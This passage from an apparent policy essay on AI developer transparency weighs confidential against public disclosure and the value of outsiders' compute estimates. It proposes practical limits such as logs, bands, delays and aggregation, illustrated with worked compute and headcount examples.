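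The promised access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

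### The objection to private disclosure

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, thinks too much disclosure is becoming private. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. The report tracks the progress of 13 organisations, based on a review of more than 150 publications. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

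This objection is strong when a confidential report replaces a public one. California's legislators made that change for assessments of risk from internal use, which large developers now summarise only for a state agency. If the agency misreads a summary or does nothing about it, outsiders have no way to notice.

The objection is weaker against proposals that combine public and confidential disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish a summary of every audit, and Belfield wants governments to receive more detail than the public gets. But readers of a certified summary still have to trust the auditor, whereas they can check a published figure for themselves.

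### Whether inference by outsiders is a harm or a service

Outside estimates are hard to classify. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect a company's distribution of compute in confidence, but they also encourage independent researchers to estimate it from public sources. If those estimates became accurate enough, confidential reporting would no longer keep the distribution secret.

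There is little evidence that anyone has been harmed by what others inferred from combining public figures. Belfield describes what competitors might learn from a company's disclosures but gives no example of a competitor doing so. The cases that Brundage and colleagues mention are thefts, which a company can't prevent by publishing less. But a company or government that benefited from combining public figures would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that inference is harmless.

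Inflection AI and OpenAI have both used estimates of a rival's compute in comparisons that promoted their own companies. Inflection AI's estimate was of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI's was of Anthropic's capacity. It isn't clear that either figure came from public information, and neither case shows that the estimate helped a company build a better model.

The benefits to the public are easier to see. Epoch AI's estimates indicate which models probably exceed legal compute thresholds, even when their developers disclose nothing. Its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending showed that a model's training compute greatly understates the resources needed to develop it. Investors could also compare Anthropic's accounts with estimates of its finances that outsiders had made before its stock-market listing.

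Bad estimates can also mislead people, as the figure of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request did, but careful independent work helps correct them.

A well-funded rival can do these calculations privately, so public estimates are most useful to people who couldn't make their own, such as journalists and small research groups. They also show developers which of their statements reveal too much. Public estimates save hostile readers some work, which matters more when an estimate draws on obscure sources than when it only multiplies two published numbers. Outside estimates of past compute and spending seem to do more good than harm. The case for publishing is weaker when an estimate would reveal a current training run or a security gap.

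### Seven practical limits

A developer can limit what its releases reveal in combination without publishing much less. The following table is the author's synthesis of the proposals and rules already described:

| Limit | Which inference it blocks | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log of all past releases, including interviews and legal filings | None alone, but it lets staff find items that combine | Nothing directly |
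| Review of each new item against the log | Simple calculations, such as combining a total with an earlier ratio | Some figures that look harmless and would have been useful |
| Fixed metrics and dates | Guesses based on a missing result or the timing of a release | Some flexibility to replace outdated measures quickly |
| Bands with fixed edges | Exact subtraction, except when a figure crosses an edge | Sight of small changes |
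| Delay | Inferences about current plans and unreleased models | The chance to react in time |
| Aggregation | Figures for one company, if enough companies contribute and none dominates | Comparison between companies |
| Confidential reporting | Calculations that need the withheld figure, unless it leaks or outsiders can estimate it | The ability to check the figure |

The review is the easiest of these proposals to abuse. To address Pozen's criticism, a company that withholds an item because of the review should have to show an independent reviewer the combination of disclosures behind the decision. A log of public statements is harmless, but notes on which statements reveal more in combination should stay confidential.

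Compute figures need the most protection. Suppose the company in the chip-hours example has published its fourfold ratio and now wants to publish its total of 50 million chip-hours. The review would show that readers could then calculate the new model's share, 40 million. If the company instead published a range of 25 to 75 million for the total, readers could only narrow the new model's share to between 20 and 60 million.

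That is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. The public could still see that the model was probably above the European threshold and below California's, and a regulator would receive the exact total in confidence.

The company could publish the exact total after a delay, but it would have to check the log again first. If it had since announced that its next model took three times as much computing as the 40-million one, readers could use the old total to work out that the next model took 120 million.

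Withholding an evaluation result usually keeps too much from the public. Suppose two successive models score 50% and 63% on a test where 85% would suggest that a model could replace the company's researchers. Reporting both scores as "50–70%" would hide a large step towards that mark. The developer should publish exact scores on a fixed list of tests, run under fixed conditions. It could show an auditor, in confidence, the transcripts and any details that would help people misuse the model, and the auditor could then say publicly whether this evidence supports the score. Rivals might use the score to estimate the model's training compute, but such estimates are often off by a factor of two or more.

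Headcount is mainly a problem when combined with capital share. The invented company's 1,000 researchers and 80% capital share implied $6 billion of spending on research compute. If the company published its exact capital share but gave its headcount as a band of 750 to 1,250, readers who knew the average cost per researcher could still estimate that spending at between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion. They could narrow the range by counting researchers on LinkedIn.

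The company would do better to publish its headcount once a year and report its capital share to the government in confidence. The government could then publish a simple average for all developers, which reveals little about any one of them. The public would learn whether the industry was spending more on computers relative to people, but not which companies were making that shift fastest.
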